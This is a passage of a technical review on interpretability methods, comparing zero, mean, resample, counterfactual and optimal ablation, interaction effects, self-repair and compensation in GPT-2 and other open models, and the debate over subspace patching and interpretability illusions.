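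|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | 1 | 1 |
| Removed | clean | corrupted | 0 | 1 |
| Restored | corrupted | clean | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | 0 | 0 |

The natural indirect effect is the cost of removing the component's clean activation from a clean run. The pure indirect effect is the gain from restoring it in a corrupted run. The interaction effect is the difference between them:

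natural indirect effect = clean − removed

pure indirect effect = restored − corrupted

interaction effect = clean − removed − restored + corrupted

It follows that

natural indirect effect = pure indirect effect + interaction effect

In the toy circuits, the interaction effect is +1 when the output needs both components and −1 when either is enough.

Removing a component and restoring it give different results because all the other components process the clean prompt in the removal test and the corrupted prompt in the restoration test. The results agree only if the component adds the same amount in both settings. A researcher who runs only the removal test, which is more common, gets a single number that mixes the component's own contribution with its dependence on the other components.

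Vaidyanathan and colleagues also work out what makes the interaction effect large. Call the change in the component's output between the two prompts d, and the change in everything that bypasses the component e. The four runs put the residual stream at the four corners of a parallelogram with sides d and e. If the rest of the model responded to the stream in a straight line, moving along d would change the output by the same amount wherever the stream stood along e, and the interaction effect would be zero. It arises only because the response curves. Formally, it equals the second derivative of the output in the directions d and e, averaged over the parallelogram, which gives the bound

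|interaction effect| ≤ |d| × |e| × greatest curvature

Here |d| and |e| are the sizes of the two changes, and the curvature is the norm of the matrix of second derivatives. The bound requires a smooth response. The toy model's ReLU has a kink, but the functions in GPT-2 are smooth.

The bound implies that similar prompts should produce small interaction effects, and the experiments are consistent with this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in GPT-2 small by each test and measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. On a grammar task in which one word changes from singular to plural, the correlation was 0.996. On the indirect-object task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated ones. It was 0.603 on a gender-bias task and 0.513 on a task about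 choosing a later year.

Correlations were lower for larger models on the indirect-object and year tasks, as low as 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on the first and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on the second. An auditor could therefore get a different list of important heads by changing only the corrupted prompt or the direction of patching.

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, because they know exactly how these transformers work. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction effects in 99 of 129 such programs, so a method may score well on these benchmarks without having to handle interaction effects.

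### Individual heads in the indirect-object circuit

The table shows six of the circuit's 26 heads, with averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero. The effects are changes in the logit difference between the right and wrong names, and the ranks are out of all 144 heads.

| Head | Role | Gain when restored (pure) | Interaction effect | Cost when removed (natural) | Rank when restored | Rank when removed |
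|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | backup | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L5H5 | induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Restoring L9H9 in a corrupted run helps more than restoring any other head. Removing it from a clean run lowers performance by only 0.294, because an interaction effect of −2.281 cancels most of its contribution. An auditor who ran only the removal test would rank L9H9, the strongest name mover, twelfth. They would also conclude that L9H6, which ranks second in the restoration test, slightly harms task performance.

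The negative name movers probably explain part of the cancellation, because removing a name mover may also remove some of their push against it. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) modelled the effect of ablating several groups of this circuit's heads at once. Of the three pairings of groups he tested, the interaction between name movers and negative name movers improved predictions on new combinations the most.

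The induction head L5H5 shows the opposite pattern. It helps to signal where the repeated name first appeared, and removing it causes a drop of 1.082. Restoring it gains almost nothing because the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, with no repetition to detect and neither "Mary" nor "John" for later heads to copy. A ranking based only on restoration would include only one of the nine heads that detect the repetition.

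For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the gain from restoration across prompts was larger than the gain's average size, so these averages can be a poor guide to any one prompt.

### Groups of heads

Testing heads one at a time does not show what happens when an auditor ablates several together. The joint damage equals the sum of the damage from ablating each head alone, plus a cross-interaction term. This term is usually negative for two heads in a chain, because once one is ablated, ablating the other does little extra damage. It is positive for two heads that can replace each other, because the full damage appears only when both are ablated.

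*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows how large the term can be. Ablating GPT-2 small's three name movers together lowered the logit difference by only 0.28. Ablating them along with the eight backup heads lowered it by 1.30, nearly twice the 0.67 total of the drops from ablating each of the eleven heads alone. For a random set of the same size, the sum of the individual drops was about equal to the drop from ablating the heads together.

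The cross-interaction does not always match the heads' labels. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that, of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Another backup head, L10H2, did take over some of the name movers' function, and the performance drop from removing it rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once they were gone. L11H2 went from harming performance to helping it. The heads' individual interaction effects showed none of these patterns.

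MLP blocks behave similarly on the year task from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), which asks the model to finish a sentence about an event that lasted from one year to another. Ablating one early MLP block does 0.374 of damage and ablating another does 0.517, but ablating both does 1.107, which is more than the sum of 0.891. Hanna and colleagues had described the early blocks mainly as a chain, but in a pure chain, ablating both would do less damage than the sum of the separate ablations.

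Oddly, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the whole indirect-object circuit reduced the logit difference more than ablating every head in the model. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with their values from the corrupted prompt lowered it by 3.68, while replacing only those of the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75. The circuit ablation caused the larger drop on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

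The other 118 heads account for the difference. Ablating them lowers the score by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. They therefore normally help, but push the model towards the wrong name once the circuit is ablated. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52.

Since the clean score averages about 3.6, a model with all its heads ablated should have almost no preference between the names, as expected if no head carries information about them. A model with only the circuit ablated should tend to prefer "John". An auditor who took the fall of 4.75 as the circuit's contribution would also be counting the harm done by heads outside the circuit.

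Interactions are not always important, even for safety behaviours. Erramilli measured how combinations of interventions changed refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model. Adding up their separate effects explained 98% of the variation on held-out combinations, and including terms for pairs did not noticeably improve the predictions.

### Cooperation and malfunction can give the same numbers

Neither the indirect effect, in the sense that McGrath and colleagues use, nor the interaction effect measures remote disruption. The toy model has already ruled out the indirect effect. The interaction effect seems closer, because it and remote disruption both depend on how one component's output combines with the rest.

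We can see why by applying the four-run formula to the toy model, with zero replacing the constant component's output and "yes" and "no" as the clean and corrupted inputs. The output is 2 when the constant component writes 4 and the answer is "yes", and 0 in the other three runs. The interaction effect is therefore 2, which is the entire deficit.

A second model has the same unit, but its components do different things. The first component writes 4 if a request mentions something dangerous and 0 otherwise. The second writes +1 if the user wants help doing it and −1 otherwise. The unit outputs 2, a refusal, only when the request mentions something dangerous and the user wants help doing it. The four runs again give 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the interaction effect is again 2. But here all four combinations occur in ordinary use, the unit handles each one correctly, and removing the first component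 causes local loss. The two models produce identical numbers, so no formula that uses only those numbers can distinguish them.

Remote disruption can also occur with no interaction effect. Suppose the output is t plus the contribution of a later unit, which is 0 when the constant component writes at least 2 and −4 when it writes 0. Zeroing the constant component then turns outputs of +1 and −1 into −3 and −5, so a model that answers "yes" only when the output is positive now always answers "no". The unit has malfunctioned, but it lowers both outputs by the same amount, so the interaction effect is 1 + 3 + 1 − 5 = 0.

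In real models, at least some interaction effects come from parts that normally work together. The S-inhibition heads depend on the heads that detect repetition, and removing either kind breaks a chain the model uses on every sentence with such repetition. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend studying interaction effects instead of trying to eliminate them.

The experiments behind Ahmad and colleagues' account of compensation provide more direct evidence. In four open models that judged statements true or false, the researchers varied the signal in one or two key neurons step by step, from its value on a true statement to its value on the matching false one. The contributions of later components changed roughly in a straight line, and lines fitted to three settings predicted the contributions at settings in between fairly well. If these components switched on only after damage,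 their contributions should have stayed flat and then jumped. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, most of them by opposing the key signal.

That result applies only within the range of values that natural inputs produce. Beyond the value for the opposite answer, the responses levelled off and the straight line no longer fitted. Many zero ablations may fall outside that range, where a steady response in the clean run does not guarantee normal behaviour.

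A cross-interaction of −2.52 is compatible with two explanations of what the 118 heads outside the indirect-object circuit are doing. They may be malfunctioning because the circuit's corrupted outputs conflict with the names in the original sentence. Or they may be doing something ordinary that the circuit normally overrides, such as favouring the name that appears most often.

The strict definition of the interaction effect requires the replacement activation to come from a real prompt, so it does not apply to zero ablation, mean ablation, or the least damaging constant that Li and Janson used. Remote disruption can still occur with a real prompt, because combining an activation from one prompt with the residual stream from another can create a state that no single prompt produces.

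An auditor can still use these measurements to decide what to examine. A large interaction effect indicates that the deficit depends on other components, and path patching can identify which ones. To find out whether those components are malfunctioning, the auditor has to compare the states they receive after the ablation with those they receive on ordinary prompts. This comparison is easy in the toy model. The constant component writes 4 on every input, so a run in which it writes 0 puts the later unit in a state that never occurs without the ablation.

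## Replacement values and the response of later components

Even omitting a component's output from the residual stream is the same as writing zeros, which later components process like any other value. The size of a deficit therefore depends on what the researcher inserts and how later components respond to it.

### What each method inserts

Suppose a component writes 5 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones, and later components use this number to determine whether the model refuses. Half the prompts are harmful. The table shows the value each common ablation method would insert on a harmful prompt.

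| Method | Value inserted | Information about the prompt that survives | Do natural prompts produce this value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | None | No |
| Mean | 3 | None | No |
| Resample (output on a random prompt) | 5 or 1 | None | Yes |
| Counterfactual (output on a matched prompt) | 1 | Whatever the two prompts share | Yes |
| Noise | 5 plus a random number | A blurred version of the original | Rarely |
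| Optimal | The constant that changes predictions least | None | Not necessarily |

Zero is an arbitrary replacement for the output of a component that normally writes 1 or 5. The mean is closer to those values, but no prompt produces either one. In a real model, a component's output is a vector of hundreds of numbers, and the average of many natural vectors can be unlike any of them.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The deviation carries the information about the prompt, so mean ablation seems the better test of local loss. But the study used zero ablation for its main results, partly because mean ablation often failed to separate one group of heads from another. The sharper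 contrast under zero ablation isn't necessarily more accurate, since some heads may have larger average outputs than others.

Resampling inserts a value that the component actually produces. On a harmful prompt, however, the inserted value changes nothing half the time, and otherwise it signals to later components that the request is harmless. The result varies with the draw, so researchers average over many draws. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts and still found large differences between them.

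Natural replacement values can also add up to an unnatural residual stream. One sign is the stream's overall size, which a normalisation step called LayerNorm divides out before the model computes its logits. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, and examined the 2% of tokens on which that head most strongly promoted the right answer. The stream shrank on 91% of these tokens after resampling, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size most, or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

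Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed in 2022, is intended to keep the replacements natural. The researcher writes down a hypothesis about what each component's output depends on, then replaces outputs with ones from other prompts that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the output of the component above depends only on whether a request is harmful, its output on any other harmful request should work equally well as a replacement. If the model stops refusing, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. The method requires a detailed hypothesis. Also, because different components may receive outputs from different prompts, the combination can still be one that no single prompt produces.

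### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson start from a question: how well could the model have done without this component? Their answer is to replace the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average of L(M(X, a), M(X)) over prompts X

Δ(opt) = the average of L(M(X, a*), M(X)) over prompts X

Here M(X) is the model's normal prediction on prompt X, and M(X, a) is its prediction when the component outputs a instead. L measures how far apart the two predictions are. Li and Janson use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure for comparing probability distributions. No formula gives a*, so they start from the component's mean output and improve it with gradient descent.

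No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average damage is an average of theirs and cannot be lower than that of the least damaging one. The mean would be the best constant if later components responded linearly to the output and L were the squared error. Mean ablation is therefore a reasonable approximation to the best constant where the rest of the model is nearly linear, but can be a poor one elsewhere.

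Li and Janson's argument for the method rests on their distinction between deletion, which removes information about the prompt, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. For example, a model might depend entirely on one component to choose between two answers, and normally be certain of its choice. If the researcher deletes the information, a sensible model would give each answer a probability of one half, for a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the component's output for the other answer, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer and the divergence is infinite, even though the component mattered equally in both cases.

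Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all remove all the information about the prompt from the component's output. Li and Janson reason that if one of them does more damage than another, the excess must come from spoofing. They don't claim that the best constant eliminates spoofing, since every possible value may convey some information to later components.

### How much the scores change

Li and Janson scored all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task with each method. A higher average score means ablation changed the model's predictions more.

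| Method | Average score | Optimal score as a share of this method's score (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Resampling did almost as much damage as zero ablation, even though it inserted only values that the components produce on real inputs. Counterfactual and optimal ablation did nearly the same damage for the median component, but the average damage was more than eight times as high under counterfactual ablation. A few components must account for most of that gap, probably ones that carry information about the names, because their counterfactual outputs represent different names.

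The choice of replacement value also affects how good a circuit looks. Li and Janson kept 1,000 of the 32,491 connections between GPT-2 small's components and ablated the rest. With optimal constants, the best circuit they found had 32% less error than with counterfactual values, 62% less than with means and 88% less than with resampling. With any of the other three methods, a computer search found circuits that were smaller than the one Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand and had about 85% less error. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-built one had only 29% less error. Depending on the replacement, an auditor could conclude that the hand-built circuit was poor or that it was nearly as good as possible.

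Noise has a similar effect on attempts to locate stored facts. Meng and colleagues (2022) added random noise to the words for a fact's subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", and then restored the clean activations of a few layers at a time to see how much of the right answer's probability returned. Li and Janson repeated this in GPT-2 XL with an optimised constant in place of the noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while no group of five layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant. Noise had made many layers seem more important, though they probably contributed little.

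In larger models, zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating the five heads most important for school mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference well within the variation between samples of the test.

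Similar results from zero ablation and mean ablation are informative only if the two methods insert different values. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the methods on grammar tests in seven models. In five of them, the drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated almost perfectly (0.988 to 0.999). But mean ablation inserted an overall average that was almost exactly zero in those models, so the two experiments were practically the same. In GPT-2, whose averages were often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

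*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example where the choice of replacement value changes the size of the effect but not the conclusion. In the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, ablating the 0.1% of neurons most important for language tasks lowered accuracy on those tasks by 19.6 percentage points when counterfactual values replaced the neurons' own, and by 6.2 points when means did. Accuracy on other tasks fell by less than one point either way. The neurons look specialised under both methods, but the estimates of how much the model's language ability depends on them differ by a factor of about three. The larger estimate may include harm from counterfactual values that point to a wrong answer.

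### What an optimised constant can hide

Optimal ablation reduces the risk of overstating a component's importance, but it can make an essential component look useless. Suppose an auditor tests the refusal component from the first example on harmful prompts only. The best constant is 5, the value the component already writes on those prompts. Replacing the component's output with this constant preserves every refusal, so the component scores zero, although it may be the only part of the model that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. By definition, the constant carries no information about any particular prompt, but none is needed here because every test prompt calls for refusal.

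Adding harmless prompts helps, because no single constant is right for both kinds. But if 99 prompts in 100 are harmful, the search can still settle on a value near 5 and be wrong for the remaining one. Safety tests often consist mostly of prompts that should produce the same response, so an auditor using this method needs a balanced set and should report the damage to performance on each kind of prompt separately.

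The constant can also help produce the behaviour itself. For an MLP block in GPT-2 small it is a vector of 768 numbers, and Li and Janson fitted separate constants for different positions in the prompt. These vectors need not resemble the block's normal outputs. Gradient descent may find one that pushes the model towards the right behaviour, much as steering does, or one that causes later components to compensate for the ablated block. A low score therefore shows only that some constant preserves the behaviour on the test prompts, not that the component contributes nothing to it.

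### The Hydra effect and self-repair

Later components may make up for an ablated component's lost contribution whatever value replaces it. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. They resample-ablated each layer of a model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player is known for. Before and after each ablation, they measured how much every layer directly raised or lowered the logit of the model's top answer.

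McGrath and colleagues found two kinds of response to ablation. After they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 raised the answer's logit more than before. Late MLP blocks, which lowered the top answer's logit in the clean run, lowered it less when an earlier layer stopped promoting that answer. They call the lowering in the clean run "erasure". At the middle layers, where both responses were strongest, the two together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

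Wang and colleagues saw similar backup behaviour in GPT-2 small and suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda checked whether the effect depended on ablating whole layers or on a narrow set of prompts. They resample-ablated single attention heads in several models, on up to a million tokens of ordinary training text, and defined self-repair as

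self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so the model did better without the head.

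On other tokens the logit fell by more than the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call this "downstream breakage" and did not study it. The extra drop could be remote disruption or, since later components may have been using the head's output, local loss. Averaging over tokens mixes breakage with repair and can make both look smaller than they are.

They traced some of the repair to LayerNorm. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the residual stream, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains. When only the final normalisation responds, the change in the logit is

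change = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

where S is the size of the stream before the ablation and S′ its size afterwards. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the stream shrinks enough to make S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change of scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution, although no later component has taken over its work. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but warn against treating this as a precise figure.

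Individual neurons accounted for much of the remaining self-repair. Suppose an early head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In the open model Llama-7B, the neuron that did most to offset one ablated head restored at least 10% of that head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear explanation.

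### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this compensation has a single explanation, which ordinary ablation cannot reveal. Comparing the clean run with one ablation gives only two points, and both a sudden jump and a straight line can pass through them. The comparison therefore cannot distinguish a component that switches on after damage from one that always responds in proportion.

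Their experiment on true and false statements therefore varied the signal in steps. The four models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. For each model, they used only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs. They then measured the difference between the average logit for the "true" words and the average logit for the "false" words.

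They call the one or two key neurons in each model the "core". Giving the core its value from the partner statement removed between 53% and 57% of the gap. For a core neuron with value a(x) on one statement and a(x′) on its partner, they define

midpoint m = (a(x) + a(x′)) / 2

contrast Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

dose λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

where v is the value the researcher inserts. The clean run has a dose of +1, the partner's value has a dose of −1, and at 0 the neuron favours neither answer. Every ablation falls somewhere on this scale, but with the standard methods the researcher does not choose where.

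In the refusal example, the midpoint is 3 and the contrast on a harmful prompt is 1 − 5 = −4. Zero ablation therefore has a dose of 2 × 3 / −4 = −1.5, which is further from the clean run than the value for a harmless prompt. On a harmless prompt, the contrast is +4 and the dose is +1.5, so zero ablation makes the "harmless" signal stronger than in the clean run. An auditor would report both changes as the effect of removing the component.

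Mean ablation has an average dose of zero if the reference prompts contain equal numbers of each kind, but the dose can be large for a single pair with a small contrast. It reached 5.1 in Ahmad and colleagues' data. Resampling from the same balanced task gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on the draw. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that this variation explains some of the noise in earlier studies. They did not repeat Rushing and Nanda's experiment on ordinary text, where other causes may also contribute.

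### The nested intervention and the affine law

Ahmad and colleagues measure what a later component does at each dose by combining two interventions. They first set the core to the chosen dose and record the gap between the answers. They then run the model again with the core at the same dose, but give the later component the activation it would have on the partner statement with the partner's core set equally far from the midpoint on the opposite side. The component's contribution, E, is the fall in the gap from the first run to the second. E is positive if the component supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes it. Because the core is equally disturbed in both runs, its own effect on the gap cancels out.

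Between doses of +1 and −1, the contribution followed roughly a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is what the component contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight, because it opposes the core's signal, and a component with a positive γ a relay.

One counterweight in the Mistral model has an own term of about −0.39 and a γ of about −0.40. In the clean run it contributes −0.39 − 0.40 = −0.79, so it opposes the verdict. With the core neutral it contributes −0.39, and with the core at the partner's value it contributes almost nothing. A researcher who compared only the clean and neutral runs would see the contribution rise by 0.40 and might conclude that the neuron had begun to support the verdict, when it was still opposing it, only less strongly.

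Ahmad and colleagues chose 81 later directions, mostly single neurons, because their weights promoted or suppressed words such as "true", "false" or "lie". Of these, 68 responded reliably to the core, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. A response counted as reliable if γ differed from zero, which does not show that the response was linear.

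The evidence for a straight-line response comes from lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and tested at +½ and −½. The typical error was within 9% of each direction's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Joining the neighbouring measurements instead gave only about a quarter of the fitted lines' squared error, so the true responses are slightly curved.

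LayerNorm's rescaling explained very little of these changes. Ahmad and colleagues measured the size of the stream in three of the models and calculated that rescaling could account for at most 4.5% of the change in each model's strongest counterweight. Rescaling also cannot make a counterweight switch from opposition to support, as some did at strong enough doses. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because swapping one value for another need not shrink the stream as deletion usually does. Ahmad and colleagues say that anyone using deletion should still control for rescaling.

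Ahmad and colleagues then applied the same method to the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, taking two name mover heads as the core. Of the ten later heads in the published circuit, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest by far was L10H7, a negative name mover that other researchers had already identified as suppressing whatever the model is about to output. Two other heads hardly responded. The tenth had a curved response, which became nearly straight once they controlled L10H7 as well. Heads before or beside the core showed no reliable response, as expected.

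### Released or recruited

Ahmad and colleagues argue from these results that ablation releases existing opposition and does not recruit a reserve. Such opposition may be common. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up components' contributions to the predicted word in 18 models and found that the contributions against it were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. However, Oskin attributes most of this opposition to maintaining the residual stream, and did not test whether the opposition weakens when a supporting component fails.

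The word "released" fits some components better than others. The Mistral neuron strongly opposes the verdict in the clean run. Several directions in the Llama model contribute almost nothing in that run, so they have little opposition that could be released, but they begin to support the verdict as the core's signal weakens. Their tendency to respond is already present in the clean run, and the law describes this tendency, though an auditor could reasonably call the result a backup.

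The evidence for the law comes from one true-or-false task, read at a single word, and one circuit in a very small model. Choosing directions by their vocabulary may have favoured some kinds of component and missed others. Most of the changes from opposition to support happen beyond a dose of −1, where the law no longer holds and the core has a more extreme value than either statement gives it. Ahmad and colleagues say that a component that had no response in the clean model and switched on only after an ablation would be a counterexample, and that their results do not rule one out elsewhere. They suggest that partial recovery after ablating a refusal direction might also be released opposition, but they have not tested this.

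### Two errors in one measurement

Disruption increases the measured deficit, while compensation by later components reduces it. Suppose removing a component's information would lower a behaviour's score by 6 points if every later component worked exactly as before. If replacing the component's output with zeros adds 3 points of disruption and compensation restores 4, the auditor measures a deficit of 5 points, which is close to 6 only because the two errors nearly cancel.

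Now suppose the auditor switches to a replacement value that causes no disruption, while compensation stays at 4. The measured deficit falls to 2. The estimate is now less accurate, even though the method is better, because the auditor has removed the error that inflated the deficit but not the one that reduced it. Optimal ablation is especially prone to this problem because it searches for the replacement value at which the model performs best.

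Using several replacements shows how much the result depends on which one is chosen, but averaging them doesn't necessarily give the correct result, because they may all trigger the same compensation. Changing the signal in steps between two natural values is more informative. If a later component's contribution changes smoothly from the clean value onwards, the auditor can estimate how much of the loss it offsets and add that amount to the measured loss. If the behaviour holds steady and then collapses at a value no prompt produces, disruption becomes the more likely explanation.

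## When an intervention creates states the model never normally reaches

Even a replacement value taken from a real prompt can put a model in an off-distribution state. The unusual part of that state may have no effect on later layers, or it may make them behave in ways they never do in ordinary use. Most research on this problem concerns interventions that make a model give a new answer, such as "Paris" in place of "Rome".

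### Mixing two natural states

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use simple geometry to show how ordinary values can combine into an unnatural state. Suppose the activations of two neurons, plotted against each other, fill a disc of radius r. One prompt produces the point furthest to the right, (r, 0) from the centre, and another produces the point at the top, (0, r). A researcher takes the first neuron's value from the first prompt and patches it into a run on the second. The new state is (r, r), and its distance from the centre is

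√(r² + r²) = r√2

This is about 41% further out than any natural state, although each neuron has a value that some prompt produces.

Patching one neuron without another can produce a combination of values that no prompt produces. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex sets of natural states, only a box with sides parallel to the axes rules this out. In such a box, any value of one neuron can occur with any value of another, which isn't the case when two neurons tend to rise and fall together.

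Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move activations from their natural distribution in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input. The second method replaces each activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes the activation as a combination of a few features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching makes the model give the answer that a hypothesis predicts. All three methods moved activations by more than the natural variation between samples. Grant and colleagues caution that this doesn't make the methods' findings wrong.

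### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless when it doesn't affect later layers. In GPT-2 small, an MLP block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity therefore have no effect on the block's output, however far an intervention moves the activity along them. Divergence can also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of a value and the intervention changes only its size.

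Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. In their example, a small network has three ReLU units and assigns an input to class A if the sum of their outputs is positive. It receives two kinds of input from each of two classes, A and B. The researcher adds the average difference between the classes to each B state, trying to turn it into an A.

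| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, after patching | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, after patching | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed if judged only by the network's answers. But the first works through unit 3, which no natural input activates, so it provides no evidence about how the network normally recognises an A.

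Moving the first patched state to the nearest point between the natural A states turns unit 3 off, and the network no longer answers A. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the success came from the divergence. But the same correction also undoes the second success, which used a unit that natural A inputs also use. Projection onto natural states can therefore reject pathways that natural inputs use as well as hidden ones.

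An intervention that looks clean on the researcher's prompts may also change behaviour on other prompts through a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues extend the network so that unit 3 and a signal from the context both push towards a third class, C. After the intervention, the network answers C once the context signal exceeds 0.75, whereas without the intervention it never answers C when the signal is below 1.

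Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. If a developer only wants to show that a direction can control a model, it may be acceptable for the intervention to work through a hidden pathway. But a hidden pathway undermines claims about the mechanism the model normally uses. Auditors make this kind of claim after an ablation, where the corresponding problem is remote disruption.

Grant and colleagues reduced divergence by adding a term to the DAS training objective that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. This did not reduce accuracy in one 7-billion-parameter model. They note that reducing divergence lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but does not eliminate it, and that they have no principled way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

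### The dispute over subspace patching

Two years earlier, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had shown that DAS can find directions that work only through a hidden pathway. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The output always equals x, and the third number carries x to the output. The first number also tracks x, but nothing uses it. The second number could change the output, but it is always 0.

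Now suppose a researcher patches the direction that combines the first and second numbers equally from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The patch uses the difference in the first number to switch on the second, so the hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5. The researcher would see the same output if this direction were where the network stores x.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small's name-completion task. A signal about which of the two names comes first passes through the residual stream around layer 8. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for that layer's MLP block, yet distributed alignment search (DAS) found a direction in it that appeared to carry the signal. Patching this direction closed 46.7% of the gap between the right and wrong names, while patching the whole block widened it by 8%. When Makelov and colleagues removed the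 part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore, the effect fell to 13.5%. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Its effects ranged from 127.5% to 140.7% and hardly depended on ignored dimensions.

Makelov and colleagues called the first result an interpretability illusion. They argued that almost any MLP block between two communicating components probably contains such a direction.

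Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group had developed DAS, rejected the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the test for illusions also rules out genuine directions. If you apply it to the third number in the toy network, which does carry x, the output after patching is only 1.8 instead of 5.

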